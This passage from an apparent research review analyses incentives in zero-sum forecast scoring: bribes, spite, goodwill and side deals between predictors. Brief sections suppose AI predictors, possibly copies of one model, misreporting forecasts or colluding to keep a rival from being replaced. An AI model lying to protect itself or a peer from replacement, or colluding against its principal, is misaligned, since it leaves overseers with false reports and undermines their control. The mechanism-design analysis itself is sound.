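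The impossibility result also applies to zero-sum scoring when the decision does not affect the event. If two predictors' raw scores range from 0 to k, their zero-sum scores range from −k to k. Adding k to each zero-sum score leaves incentives unchanged and gives payments that are never negative and always add up to a budget of 2k. Wüthrich and colleagues studied payment rules of this kind. Under zero-sum scoring, the predictors fund the payments themselves, so the principal can raise k without spending anything, but no finite k removes the distortion.

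The result also seems to rule out Boutilier's suggestion that a principal unsure of the stake might still get fully honest forecasts by choosing somewhat at random, with the probability of each decision changing smoothly with the report. Under such a rule, even a tiny lie makes the expert's favorite decision slightly more likely. The model of Wüthrich and colleagues covers random choices too, because their proof uses only the expected decision.

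### Spending the budget where the decision is sensitive

To get close to this limit, Wüthrich and colleagues designed what they call the adaptive-payment mechanism. The principal follows the target function and pays a proper score that is steeper where the decision responds more to reports. With a single predictor who believes q and reports r, the expected payment changes with the report at the rate

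(β/6) × (1 + |f′(r)| / total variation of f) × (q − r).

The first term in the middle bracket spreads half the incentive evenly over all possible reports, and the second puts the other half where f is steep. For target functions that rise linearly over some range and are flat outside it, the resulting distortion matches the lower bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The guarantee covers every report a rational predictor might make, including reports outside equilibrium.

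In their flood-barrier example, a city plans to spend 30 + 100 × (average forecast probability of a severe flood), in millions of dollars. It consults 20 experts and has $5 million to pay them. Because the spending rule is a straight line, the mechanism reduces to a quadratic score. An expert who reports r receives, in millions,

(1/12) × (xr − r²/2 + 1),

where x is 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.90 earns about $124,600 if there is a flood and $49,600 if there isn't.

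An original calculation shows how much a stake can distort the reports. Suppose each expert gains $500 for every $1 million the city spends. Raising one report by a small amount e raises spending by $5e million, which is worth $0.0025e million to that expert. An expert who has already overstated by z loses $(1/12)ze million in expected score by adding another e. The gain equals the loss when z = 0.0025 × 12 = 0.03. Every expert therefore overstates by 0.03, and the city spends $3 million too much.

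For the same figures, Wüthrich and colleagues give an upper bound of $6 million and a lower bound, which holds for any mechanism, of about $15,000. The theorems show how the distortion grows with the stakes and shrinks with the budget, but they leave its size very uncertain.

They suggest three ways to reduce it: a bigger budget, a less responsive decision or more predictors. Adding predictors looks cheap, but they note that splitting a fixed budget among more people gives each less reason to work on the forecast. Adding predictors also depends on holding the total stake γ constant. If the city doubled the panel to 40 and each new expert had the same $500 stake, every expert would still overstate by 0.03 and the city would still overspend by $3 million. New experts help only if their stakes are smaller than the existing average or point the other way.

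### Why a bribe can be priced out

The result is different if someone has to pay to create the stake. Wüthrich and colleagues consider a construction company that earns a 5% profit on whatever the city spends and can bribe experts with a share of the spending. They show that if the budget for paying experts is large enough, the company does best by offering no bribe, and all the experts then report honestly. In the flood example, a budget of $100 million is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100.

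The calculation above helps explain this. Under the $5 million budget, stakes that added up to 1% of spending raised spending by $3 million, so bribes of 0.1% would raise it by $300,000, which is worth $15,000 to the company. But the company would owe the experts 0.1% of all spending, including the $30 million or more that the city was going to spend anyway. That comes to at least $30,000, so even the first small bribe loses money.

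An expert who already owns shares in the company has paid for them, so the city can't make that stake unprofitable. It can only make lying more expensive, and some small lie will always be worthwhile.

The theorem requires the city to spend something whatever the forecasts are, because otherwise a bribe might cost the company almost nothing. It also assumes that bribes are proportional to total spending. Without that assumption, a company that could see the reports could pay for them directly. Raising a report by 0.10 costs an honest expert (1/24) × 0.10² million, or about $417. Compensating all 20 experts for doing so would cost about $8,300 and bring the company 5% of an extra $10 million, or $500,000. Even if the reports were secret, the company could still avoid proportional bribes by promising a bonus only on spending above the level it expected anyway.

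Wüthrich and colleagues also simulated a lender that asks people in a village how likely a borrower is to repay. They based the simulation on a study they had run in Uganda with Makerere University. In the study, they lent about $80 each to 79 farmers in four villages, 85% of whom repaid in full, and collected 340 forecasts from other villagers. They used the study only for realistic distributions of repayment rates and opinions, and it did not use the adaptive mechanism.

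The simulated lender earns 20% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan otherwise. Lending the full amount to everyone would yield an average profit of 0.85 × 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.02 per unit lent. The lender instead adjusts each loan to the forecasts and sets its budget high enough to deter a briber who would gain 10% of the loan.

| Predictors per borrower | Best average profit | Best return on money lent |
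|---|---|---|
| None (lend to everyone) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0186 | 0.0188 |
| 500 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.0567 |

With ten predictors, the mechanism did slightly worse than lending to everyone, although it did better when the lender made loans respond less to the forecasts. The large gains required hundreds of predictors, but the real study collected only about four forecasts per borrower. By the paper's formula, payments to 500 predictors would total less than a dollar on an $80 loan, which gives each of them little reason to think about the question. The simulation also assumed honest reporting on the basis of the theorem, so it measures how much honest forecasts are worth to a lender, not whether people would resist a bribe.

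### Adding compensation to zero-sum scoring

In the models of Boutilier and of Wüthrich and colleagues, the decision has no effect on the event, so the principal can always check the forecast. Hudson's setting is harder because the principal sees only the result of the action it takes, but compensation can still work there. Suppose again that predictor 1 values B at v. If the principal deducts v from predictor 1's zero-sum score whenever it takes B, the deduction cancels the value predictor 1 places on B. Predictor 1's total payoff is then just its zero-sum score, and Hudson's proof applies again.

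But these payments differ between actions, so the principal loses the symmetry that spared it from putting values on outcomes. To set them, the principal needs to know how much the predictor values every action, or every outcome if the predictor cares about outcomes, and it may know these values less well than its own. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a principal who always takes the decision that looks best can't, in general, get an expert to reveal both its stake and its forecast truthfully.

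A deduction based on a wrong estimate of a predictor's stake can itself create a stake. If the principal deducts w, predictor 1 behaves as if it valued B at v − w. With an honest rival and the optimistic rule, predictor 1 gains by steering the principal to B only if v − w is more than 0.01, so the estimate has to be quite precise. Deducting 0.05 from a predictor with no stake would give it a reason to argue against B, which would do harm whenever B was slightly better.

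The payments also stop adding up to zero. Boutilier studied a market in which each expert pays off the previous one, which normally caps the principal's costs. He found that when experts were self-interested and free to stay out, the principal generally had to add a subsidy that grew in proportion to the number of experts, even when they all had the same stake.

A principal willing to give up symmetry has a simpler option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that the principal can ask one expert to recommend an action and pay according to the outcome. If the payment is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, a predictor in the running example that recommends B instead of A gives up 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 in expected payment. It therefore gains from recommending B only if its stake in B is above 0.10, ten times the threshold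 under zero-sum scoring with the quadratic score. More generally, the predictor's loss from steering is proportional to the gap between the actions instead of the square of the gap, so it is much larger when the gap is small. However, the principal has to say how good each outcome is, and it receives a recommendation instead of probabilities.

### Choosing at random

Randomization keeps the probabilities and lets the principal check forecasts for every action some of the time. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a market can strictly reward honest forecasts for all actions only if each action has some chance of being taken. The principal divides the score for the action it takes by the chance of taking that action. If it takes B one time in ten, it multiplies the score for the forecast about B by ten, so on average each forecast counts as much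 as if the principal had tested every action. They compare this to a teaching assistant who grades one randomly chosen question per exam and weights it by how unlikely it was to be picked, so students have no reason to neglect any question.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the idea to markets where people trade contracts. A contract on an action with a 1% chance would pay $100 if the principal took that action and the predicted outcome followed. The main drawback is that the most the principal might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of an action approaches zero. The principal must also be willing to take an action it believes is worse, such as hiring the slower of two developers, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior".

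Both papers by Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no preferences among the actions. An original calculation shows what happens if one does. Let the principal take the better-looking action with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.10, and let a lone predictor value B at v. The cheapest lie is to report just under 0.55 for A and just over 0.55 for B. Both errors now count in full, so the lie costs

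0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

It raises the chance of B from 0.10 to 0.90, which is worth 0.80v. The predictor therefore lies if v is more than 0.00625.

Random choice helps with a lone predictor, which could otherwise understate A without that forecast ever being tested. But the resulting threshold is lower than the 0.01 that an honest rival provides under the optimistic rule without randomization. Combining an honest rival with randomization raises the threshold only to 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125, and the principal then takes the worse action a tenth of the time. The incentive to lie disappears entirely only if both actions are equally likely regardless of the forecasts, which makes the forecasts useless to the principal.

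### Recruiting predictors with opposed stakes

Gentzkow and Kamenica note that adversarial courts and protections for the press rest partly on the belief that competition reveals information. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by Milgrom and Roberts, is the classic analysis. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

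This result assumes verifiable information, meaning that a party may withhold a fact but can't fake one. For example, a seller can show an inspection report or hide it. A probability isn't verifiable in this way, because no one can prove that the chance of success is 0.60 rather than 0.50. Milgrom and Roberts found that even when facts are verifiable, competition is not generally sufficient if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences.

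Other economists have studied advice that costs nothing to give and that no one can check. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, gave a decision-maker two perfectly informed experts and found no equilibrium in which the experts reveal everything they know. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, according to the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), allowing rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything.

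*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when the unknown has several dimensions, two experts can generally reveal everything, however strongly their interests conflict. But *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi) showed that large biases in dissimilar directions can prevent this when the range of possibilities is restricted, as it is for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) found that one expert may be better than two if the decision-maker doesn't know how biased each expert is.

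In these models of unchecked advice, the decision-maker interprets each claim using what it knows about the speaker's bias. A principal that scores forecasts and follows a fixed rule doesn't do this, so the results don't carry over directly. Under zero-sum scoring with the optimistic rule, opposed stakes led to a bidding contest that the predictor with the larger stake could win regardless of which action was better.

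Opposed stakes work much better when the decision moves smoothly with the average forecast. In the flood example, suppose ten of the experts gain $500 for every $1 million the city spends and the other ten lose $500. The first ten overstate the probability by 0.03 and the others understate it by the same amount, so the average is correct and the city spends the right amount. To recruit such a panel, the city needs to know only that the two sides' stakes balance, not how large they are. If the first ten gained $1,000 instead, they would overstate by 0.06, the average would be too high by 0.015, and the city would overspend by $1.5 million.

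## Formal analysis: a predictor that cares how its rival does

A predictor may also care how its rival does. One forecasting firm may own shares in another, two colleagues may be friends or enemies, and two AI systems may be copies of the same model. Wanting the rival to receive a higher zero-sum score is mostly harmless, but wanting it to be more accurate, or to keep its job, can bring back the incentive to manipulate. The calculations below extend Hudson's model and are original unless a source is cited.

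### The rival's zero-sum score

With two predictors, if predictor 1's zero-sum score is z, its rival's is −z. Suppose predictor 1 values each unit of the rival's score as much as w units of its own. Its total is then

z + w(−z) = (1 − w)z.

For any w below 1, this is a positive multiple of predictor 1's own score, so the same reports maximize both and Hudson's proof applies unchanged. A firm that owns 30% of its rival has w = 0.3 and behaves as if the principal paid it 70% of its score. A spiteful predictor has a negative w. If w = −1, it values its rival's losses as much as its own gains, so its incentive to be accurate is twice as strong as if it cared only about its own score.

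An honest predictor can help its rival only by making its own forecast worse, and it loses one unit for every unit the rival gains. Helping therefore leaves it worse off if it values the rival's units less than its own. A spiteful predictor can't gain by being dishonest either, because the only way to lower the rival's score is to be more accurate, and an honest predictor is already as accurate as it can be.

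At w = 1, predictor 1 is indifferent to how the scoring turns out. In the running example, where A has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome and B has 0.50, predictor 1 might report 0.70 for B. The principal would take B, the honest rival would gain 0.04, and neither predictor would have a reason to change its report. So one indifferent predictor is enough to break Hudson's guarantee.

Above 1, predictor 1 is better off with a lower score. Against an honest rival and the optimistic rule, its best report in the running example is 0 for A. The principal still chooses A because of the rival's forecast, so it is not harmed, and predictor 1 loses 0.60² = 0.36. But if B's chance were only 0.20, predictor 1 could lose more by reporting that B was certain to succeed. The principal would then choose B, and predictor 1 would lose 0.80² = 0.64.

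Goodwill short of this still matters if the predictor also has a stake in the decision. Overstating B costs predictor 1 an average of k·d², where d is the gap between the actions and k is the scale of the scores. The rival receives that amount, so predictor 1 minds the loss less, and the lie pays when

v > (1 − w)·k·d².

At w = 0.9 and k = 1, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the predictor is spiteful, with w = −1, the threshold rises to 0.02. A principal that suspected goodwill of w = 0.9 could restore the original threshold by multiplying all scores by ten.

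### More than two predictors

With three predictors, if predictor 1 puts a weight of w on predictor 2's zero-sum score, its total in terms of the raw scores is

(1 − w/2)s₁ + (w − 1/2)s₂ − ((1 + w)/2)s₃.

The three weights add up to zero, so the predictability of the action still cancels. If the rivals are honest, predictor 1 does best by being honest too, provided the weight on s₁ is positive. That weight is positive when w is below 2, or below n − 1 with n predictors. The same limit applies to a predictor that cares about its rivals' average score. If it puts a weight of w on every rival's score, the limit is 1 again, because the rivals' scores add up to the negative of its own.

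Goodwill toward one rival also harms the principal less when the panel is larger. At w = 0.9, the smallest stake that makes lying worthwhile in the running example is 0.001 with one rival, 0.0055 with two and 0.009 with nine.

Favoritism well below the limit of n − 1 can still create bad equilibria. Suppose three predictors honestly report 0.50 for B but understate A by different amounts, and each values its favorite's score as much as its own. The principal takes B, and everyone scores zero. The table shows what would happen if only one of them corrected its forecast for A to 0.60, which would lead the principal to take A.

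| Predictor | Favorite | Forecast for A | Own gain from correcting it | Favorite's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.039 | 0.040 |

Each predictor would hurt its favorite more than it helped itself by making the correction, so none of them makes it. If predictor 3 had no favorite, it would make the correction and keep the 0.039. With goodwill below 0.5, this kind of equilibrium cannot arise under the optimistic rule, because each predictor then gains from the mistakes of every rival, including its favorite. These predictors act separately. Chun and Shachter (2012) proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that even predictors that care only about their own payments can gain by coordinating their reports.

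### Why spite does more damage in auctions

Economists have mostly studied spite in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a bidder who cares only about its own profit can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) gives an example with two bidders whose values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If one bids its value and the other dislikes its rival's profit as much as it likes its own, the spiteful bidder's best bid is (v + 1)/2, where v is its value. A spiteful bidder who values the item at 0.40 therefore bids 0.70. It sometimes wins and pays more than 0.40, but the harm it does by raising the rival's price outweighs that loss.

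Spite can also make bids more honest. In first-price auctions, winners pay their own bids, so selfish bidders bid less than the item is worth to them. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham found in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that bidders in these auctions become "more truthful" the more spiteful they are.

The second-price auction is vulnerable because a losing bid sets the winner's price. Raising that bid slightly costs the loser almost nothing and can cost the winner a lot. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies an even milder form of spite, in which bidders harm others only when doing so costs them nothing. It is motivated by Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, where the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a competitor for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the company had chosen not to hurt the others, "and they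 chose to hurt us".

Aradhye and colleagues prove that, for a single item, the only auctions that withstand such spite offer the item to one bidder after another, in a fixed order and at prices set in advance. An auction that must also treat all bidders alike, or never let a lower bidder beat a higher one, can withstand spite only by never selling the item. Zero-sum scoring with two predictors treats both alike and still withstands spite, because any change that leaves one predictor's score the same also leaves the other's the same, which is not true of bidders' profits in an auction.

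*An Externality-Robust Auction* (Bartling and Netzer, 2014) protects an auction by preventing bidders from changing an honest rival's payoff. The highest bidder pays its own bid, and each bidder receives a bonus that depends only on its own bid. With two bidders and values spread evenly from 1 to 100, a bid of 50 earns a bonus of 12.25 and a bid of 80 earns 31.6. The bonus is just large enough to make honest bidding worthwhile. An honest winner pays exactly what the item is worth to it, so it makes no profit on the item that a rival could reduce by bidding differently.

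They tested the design on pairs of anonymous participants, rematched in each of 24 rounds. Participants bid about 10% above value on average in second-price auctions, but did not overbid on average in the new auction. When they played the second-price auction against a computer, which has no payoff to damage, average overbidding fell to about 4%. Much of the overbidding therefore seems to come from feelings about the other person, even a stranger.

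Zero-sum scoring takes the opposite approach, since any gain in one predictor's score lowers the other's by the same amount. It still works when a predictor is altruistic or spiteful because the two scores are exact opposites and the predictor weighs them in fixed proportions. It therefore covers fewer kinds of preferences than Bartling and Netzer's auction, which also works for people who dislike inequality.

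### Predictors that dislike unequal scores

In a standard model of inequality aversion by Fehr and Schmidt, a person's satisfaction is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the other is behind).

Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, show how such feelings can disrupt a trading scheme that would be optimal for selfish people. In one of their laboratory games, a buyer who valued the good highly earned 3.99 by saying so, and the seller earned 6.65. Buyers could cut the seller's payoff to 5.52 by claiming a low value and giving up 0.02 of their own payoff. A noticeable fraction of them did so. When the researchers changed the rules so that one person's report could no longer affect an honest partner's payoff, the lying stopped.

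Inequality aversion does not tempt a predictor to lie if its rival is honest, because two honest predictors receive the same score whatever happens. The trouble is that two predictors with identical false forecasts also receive the same score. Suppose both report 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B. If one corrects its forecast for A, it gains on average but makes the scores unequal, and it falls behind whenever A turns out badly. The smallest correction that gets A chosen is the most tempting, and even that is not worthwhile if

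1.21β + 0.79α > 0.21.

With α and β equal, any value above about 0.11 is enough. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but Hudson's guarantee that every equilibrium leads to the best action no longer holds. The scores give the predictors no incentive to switch to the false reports, but if they switch for another reason, such as a shared stake, a mild dislike of outscoring each other can keep them there.

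Making a scheme immune to every such feeling can be expensive. In the trading experiments of Bierbrauer and colleagues, the fully protected scheme earned the seller less than the conventional one, because too few buyers had social motives to justify its cost. A scheme that protected only against the lies people had been tempted to tell did better than the conventional one.

### The rival's accuracy

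A predictor may care about its rival's raw score instead of its zero-sum score. Two forecasters from the same firm, for instance, may both want the firm to look accurate. If predictor 1 puts a weight of b on its rival's raw score, its total is

s₁ − s₂ + b·s₂ = s₁ − (1 − b)s₂.

The weights now add up to b instead of zero, so the predictability of the action no longer cancels out. Suppose A has a 0.40 chance of a good outcome and B has 0.20. Honest forecasts have an expected raw score of 0.76 if the principal takes A and 0.84 if it takes B, because B's failure is easier to predict. With an honest rival and the optimistic rule, predictor 1 can get B chosen by reporting just above 0.40 for it. This lowers predictor 1's zero-sum score by about 0.20² = 0.04 and raises the rival's raw score by 0.08, so predictor 1 gains overall if b is more than 0.5.

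At b = 1, predictor 1 cares only about its own raw score, like a lone predictor under an ordinary scoring rule. If its rival is honest, predictor 1 still cannot get B chosen by understating A alone, but overstating B gives it a raw score of about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for honesty.

When the actions are close, much less goodwill is enough to make lying worthwhile. If B's chance were 0.39, overstating it by 0.01 would incur a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001 and raise the rival's raw score by 0.0021, so any b above about 0.05 would be enough. Raising the scale k doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies the rival's raw score as well as the penalty.

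When two predictors care about each other's accuracy, neither has to tell a lie that lowers its own score. In the example with chances of 0.40 and 0.20, both can report just under 0.20 for A and the honest 0.20 for B. The principal takes B, and both have an expected raw score of 0.84. If one corrected its forecast for A, the principal would take A instead. That predictor would gain 0.04 in zero-sum score, but its rival's raw score would fall by 0.12, to 0.72. The drop outweighs the gain if b is more than a third.

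A predictor that wants its rival to be less accurate instead favors actions that are hard to predict. In the original running example, where B is a coin toss, choosing B instead of A lowers an honest rival's raw score by 0.01. Overstating B also lowers the predictor's own payment by 0.01, so lying is worthwhile if the predictor cares more about reducing the rival's accuracy than about its own payment.

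A predictor that takes pride in its own accuracy has a similar problem. If it values its zero-sum score plus *a* times its raw score, then in the example with chances of 0.40 and 0.20 it gains by overstating B when *a* is greater than 1. A principal can create such motives by accident. If it publishes raw scores and clients use them to choose forecasters, each forecaster has a reason to prefer predictable actions, whatever the principal subtracts from its pay.

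### Wanting to finish ahead

A zero-sum score rewards a predictor for the margin by which it beats its rival. A predictor that cares only about finishing ahead should not report honestly. If the rival reports an honest 0.60 for A, reporting 0.60 would only tie, but a forecast of 0.61 scores higher whenever the outcome is good, so it wins 60% of the time.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyzed two forecasters who each want both a good score and a bonus for outscoring the other. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their reported probabilities toward zero or one. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but a decision-maker who allows for the exaggeration can still recover well-calibrated probabilities.

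How far a forecaster should exaggerate depends on how well it can guess the rival's report. Suppose the rival is equally likely to report anything between 0.50 and 0.70, and predictor 1, which believes 0.60, values winning at m on top of its zero-sum score. Within that range, a report of r wins with probability r − 0.10, so predictor 1 maximizes

m(r − 0.10) − (r − 0.60)².

The best report is 0.60 + m/2. If winning is worth 0.10, predictor 1 reports 0.65.

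Many forecasting competitions award prizes by rank alone. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) describes the most popular rule as giving the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with ranking by using an example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.80 and 0.90. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which it gives a 20% chance. If it instead reports anything above 0.90, it wins if the event happens, which it gives an 80% chance.

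Competitors take advantage of this. In 2017, Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, hosted a contest to forecast college basketball games. The winner told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and the forecasts others were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

This motive distorts the forecasts more than it distorts the principal's choice, at least when the rival is honest. To get B chosen in the running example, a predictor must report more than 0.60 for it, and that forecast beats the honest 0.50 only half the time. Reporting 0.61 for A wins more often, so the predictor has no reason to try to get B chosen. But if both predictors care only about winning, there is an equilibrium in which both report that A and B are certain to succeed. Every contest then ends in a tie, neither predictor can win more than half the time by changing its report,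 and the principal learns nothing about which action is better.

### Prizes that reward accuracy

To curb the rivalry, Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed "joint scoring rules" that encourage forecasters to cooperate by sharing business between them. Hudson's rules have the same name but a different aim, since they set predictors against each other.

Witkowski and colleagues keep the competition but award the prize by lottery. They first prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always strictly reward honesty. Such a contest has only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so an honest forecast cannot always be strictly better than every other. In their lottery, a forecaster's chance of winning is

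1/n + (its zero-sum score)/n,

where n is the number of forecasters and raw scores lie between 0 and 1. The zero-sum score comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who designed it to reward the better forecasters. Dividing each score by the total would also produce chances that add up to one, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it would bias forecasts toward less likely outcomes.

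The chance of winning rises linearly with the zero-sum score, so a forecaster that wants only the prize should maximize its expected score. A forecast of 0.61 against an honest 0.60 now has a 49.995% chance of winning instead of 60%. The lottery also works for risk-averse forecasters, because with a single prize they care only about their chance of getting it. For the same reasons, Hudson's proof extends to predictors that care only about winning such a prize.

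However, the prize often goes to the less accurate forecaster. If an event's true probability is 0.60 and one forecaster reports 0.60 while the other reports 0.80, the accurate one wins only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can give the more accurate of two forecasters a better chance when there is only one event. With many independent events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. At 52% per event, it takes about 1,700 events to reach 95%.

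Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that some other ways of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

A lottery cannot help with a predictor that wants the higher score for its own sake. Such a predictor would still exaggerate if it could find out afterwards who scored higher, so the principal would have to keep the raw scores secret.

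### What happens to the rival outside the scoring

A predictor may also want its rival to keep its job, stay in business or, if the rival is an AI system, remain in use. This motive works like any other stake, and researchers have begun to test for it in AI models.

Suppose the principal is choosing between replacing predictor 2 (action A, with a 0.60 chance of a good outcome) and keeping it (action B, with a 0.50 chance). If predictor 1 values its rival's survival at more than 0.01, it gains by overstating B. Predictor 2 presumably wants to survive too, so both prefer B and can understate A without losing any score. If predictor 1 is hostile instead, the two prefer different actions, and the one with the larger stake can secure the action it prefers, even if that action is worse. Spite toward the rival itself may therefore be harmful, unlike spite toward its zero-sum score.

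A friendly predictor can also take on a stake that belongs only to its rival. Suppose predictor 2 values B at v, and predictor 1 puts a weight of w on everything its rival gains, including that stake. Overstating B is then worth w·v to predictor 1 and costs it (1 − w) × 0.01, so it lies when

v > 0.01 × (1 − w)/w.

At w = 0.5 this threshold is 0.01, so predictor 1 lies for its rival as readily as the rival would lie for itself. At w = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.001.

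The rival's survival may also depend on its scores. Suppose predictor 2 mistakenly reports 0.80 for A, and predictor 1 knows that the true chance is 0.60. An honest forecast would give predictor 1 an average score of 0.04 and its rival −0.04. Suppose it would also make the principal 20 percentage points more likely to drop the rival, whose survival predictor 1 values at 0.25. Predictor 1's expected loss from this is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which exceeds the 0.04 it would gain, so it does better by also reporting 0.80. Both predictors then score zero, and the principal receives two matching forecasts and no sign that either is wrong. The principal can remove this motive by deciding in advance how long it will keep each predictor, but it then has to keep an inaccurate one until the term ends.

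## Formal analysis: side arrangements between predictors

A side arrangement is an agreement or tacit understanding between predictors that the principal did not set up. Two consultants might agree on what to forecast, or one company might own both AI systems that a principal has set against each other. Under zero-sum scoring, two predictors cannot raise their combined score, but cooperating on anything else does not lower it. In larger panels, some predictors can also gain score at the expense of the rest. Calculations below without a cited source are original.

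### Two predictors

Two zero-sum scores always add up to zero:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₁) = 0.

The two predictors' scores sum to zero for any reports, any action and any outcome. Two predictors that value only their scores therefore have no reason to make a deal, because one can gain only what the other loses. But it also means that no joint lie can lower their combined score.

In the running example, action A has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome and B has 0.50. Suppose predictor 1 values B at only 0.001 and predictor 2 doesn't care which action the principal takes. Under the optimistic rule, predictor 1 would lose 0.01 by overstating B against an honest rival, so it stays honest when acting alone. If the two can make a binding agreement, both can report 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B. The principal then takes B, both predictors score zero, and predictor 1 pays predictor 2 half of its 0.001. Both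 are better off than if they had been honest.

More generally, let v₁ and v₂ be the amounts by which each predictor prefers B to A, negative if it prefers A. The pair gains v₁ + v₂ by getting B chosen, so any positive total makes an arrangement worthwhile, regardless of the gap between the actions or the scale of the scores. If A had a 0.99 chance of success and B had 0.01, a lone predictor would lose about 0.96 by overstating B, but two predictors could both report 0 for A and lose nothing, even if all scores were multiplied by 100.

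A deal can also replace the bidding contest between predictors with opposite stakes. In the earlier example, predictor 1 valued B at 0.04, predictor 2 valued A at 0.02, and predictor 1 won by forecasting just above 0.65 for B. Predictor 2 earned 0.0225 from that overstatement. If predictor 1 instead paid predictor 2 0.0225 to understate A, both would do as well as before, and the principal would no longer receive an inflated forecast for B, which it might eventually have noticed.

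In the simplest contract, the two predictors share their scores equally. The scores sum to zero, so each predictor receives zero whatever it reports, and the scoring no longer affects either of them. A company that owns both predictors and collects both payments is in the same position without a contract, so it has no financial reason to make either forecast accurate.

### Why groups help in Hudson's theorem

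Hudson also studied groups of predictors and found that their cooperation helps the principal. The theorem concerns strong equilibria under the mean rule. A strong equilibrium is a set of reports that no group of predictors can change together in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none.

Suppose four predictors all falsely report 0 for A and honestly report 0.50 for B. No single predictor can get A chosen, because even if it reported 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.375, and the principal would still take B. The false reports are therefore an ordinary equilibrium. But if two predictors together report 0.60 for A and 0 for B, the averages become 0.30 and 0.25, and the principal takes A. Each of the two expects to gain 0.24 from the others' errors, so the false reports are not a strong equilibrium.

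The pair helps the principal only because it is free to betray the other two. If each of the four predictors valued B at 0.05 and they all signed a binding contract, they could keep reporting 0 for A. Their scores would add up to zero, and together they would gain 0.20 from the principal's choice. The contract would stop two of them from breaking away, even though each would gain 0.24 and lose only 0.05 by doing so.

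Even under the optimistic rule, a tiny shared stake can give a group of predictors reason to mislead the principal. Suppose two predictors each value B at 0.001. Honest reporting is still an ordinary equilibrium, because either would lose 0.01 by overstating B alone. But it isn't a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by understating A together.

### Gaining score from the other predictors

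With three or more predictors, the members of a coalition that leaves someone out can misreport together and receive a higher total score than honest reports would have given them, whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter call this arbitrage, and it is possible even if the members have no stake in the decision.

Suppose predictor 1 believes an event has a probability of 0.20 and predictor 2 believes it has a probability of 0.80. If both report honestly, one gets a raw score of 0.36 and the other 0.96, for a total of 1.32 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.50 instead, the total is 1.50, which is 0.18 higher.

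Under Hudson's formula with three predictors, half of any gain in the pair's raw total cancels out, because each member's raw score also counts against the other member. The pair keeps the other half, 0.09, and the third predictor's score falls by the same amount.

If the third predictor also reports 0.50, for example, honest reporting would give the pair a combined score of −0.09 and the third predictor a score of 0.09. Colluding brings all three scores to zero. The pair gains 0.09 whatever the third predictor reports, so it doesn't need to know anything about the event or the third predictor to benefit.

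For a coalition of c members in a panel of n, the gain under the quadratic score is

(n − c)/(n − 1) × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where the sum runs over the members' beliefs pᵢ and p̄ is their average. The formula gives zero when the coalition includes everyone. It also shows that the gain depends on disagreement. If the pair had believed 0.40 and 0.60, they would have gained only 0.01.

Chun and Shachter proved that this kind of arbitrage is possible with any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. Any coalition of two or more predictors that leaves out at least one other can do it whenever its members disagree. Their formula subtracts the average score of all the predictors, including the one being paid, which makes every payment smaller by a fixed proportion. In the example, the pair would gain 0.06 instead of 0.09.

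The best joint report depends on the scoring rule. For the quadratic score, it is the average of the members' beliefs. For the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, two members who believe 0.10 and 0.40 are guaranteed a profit if both report 0.275, but not if both report the average, 0.25.

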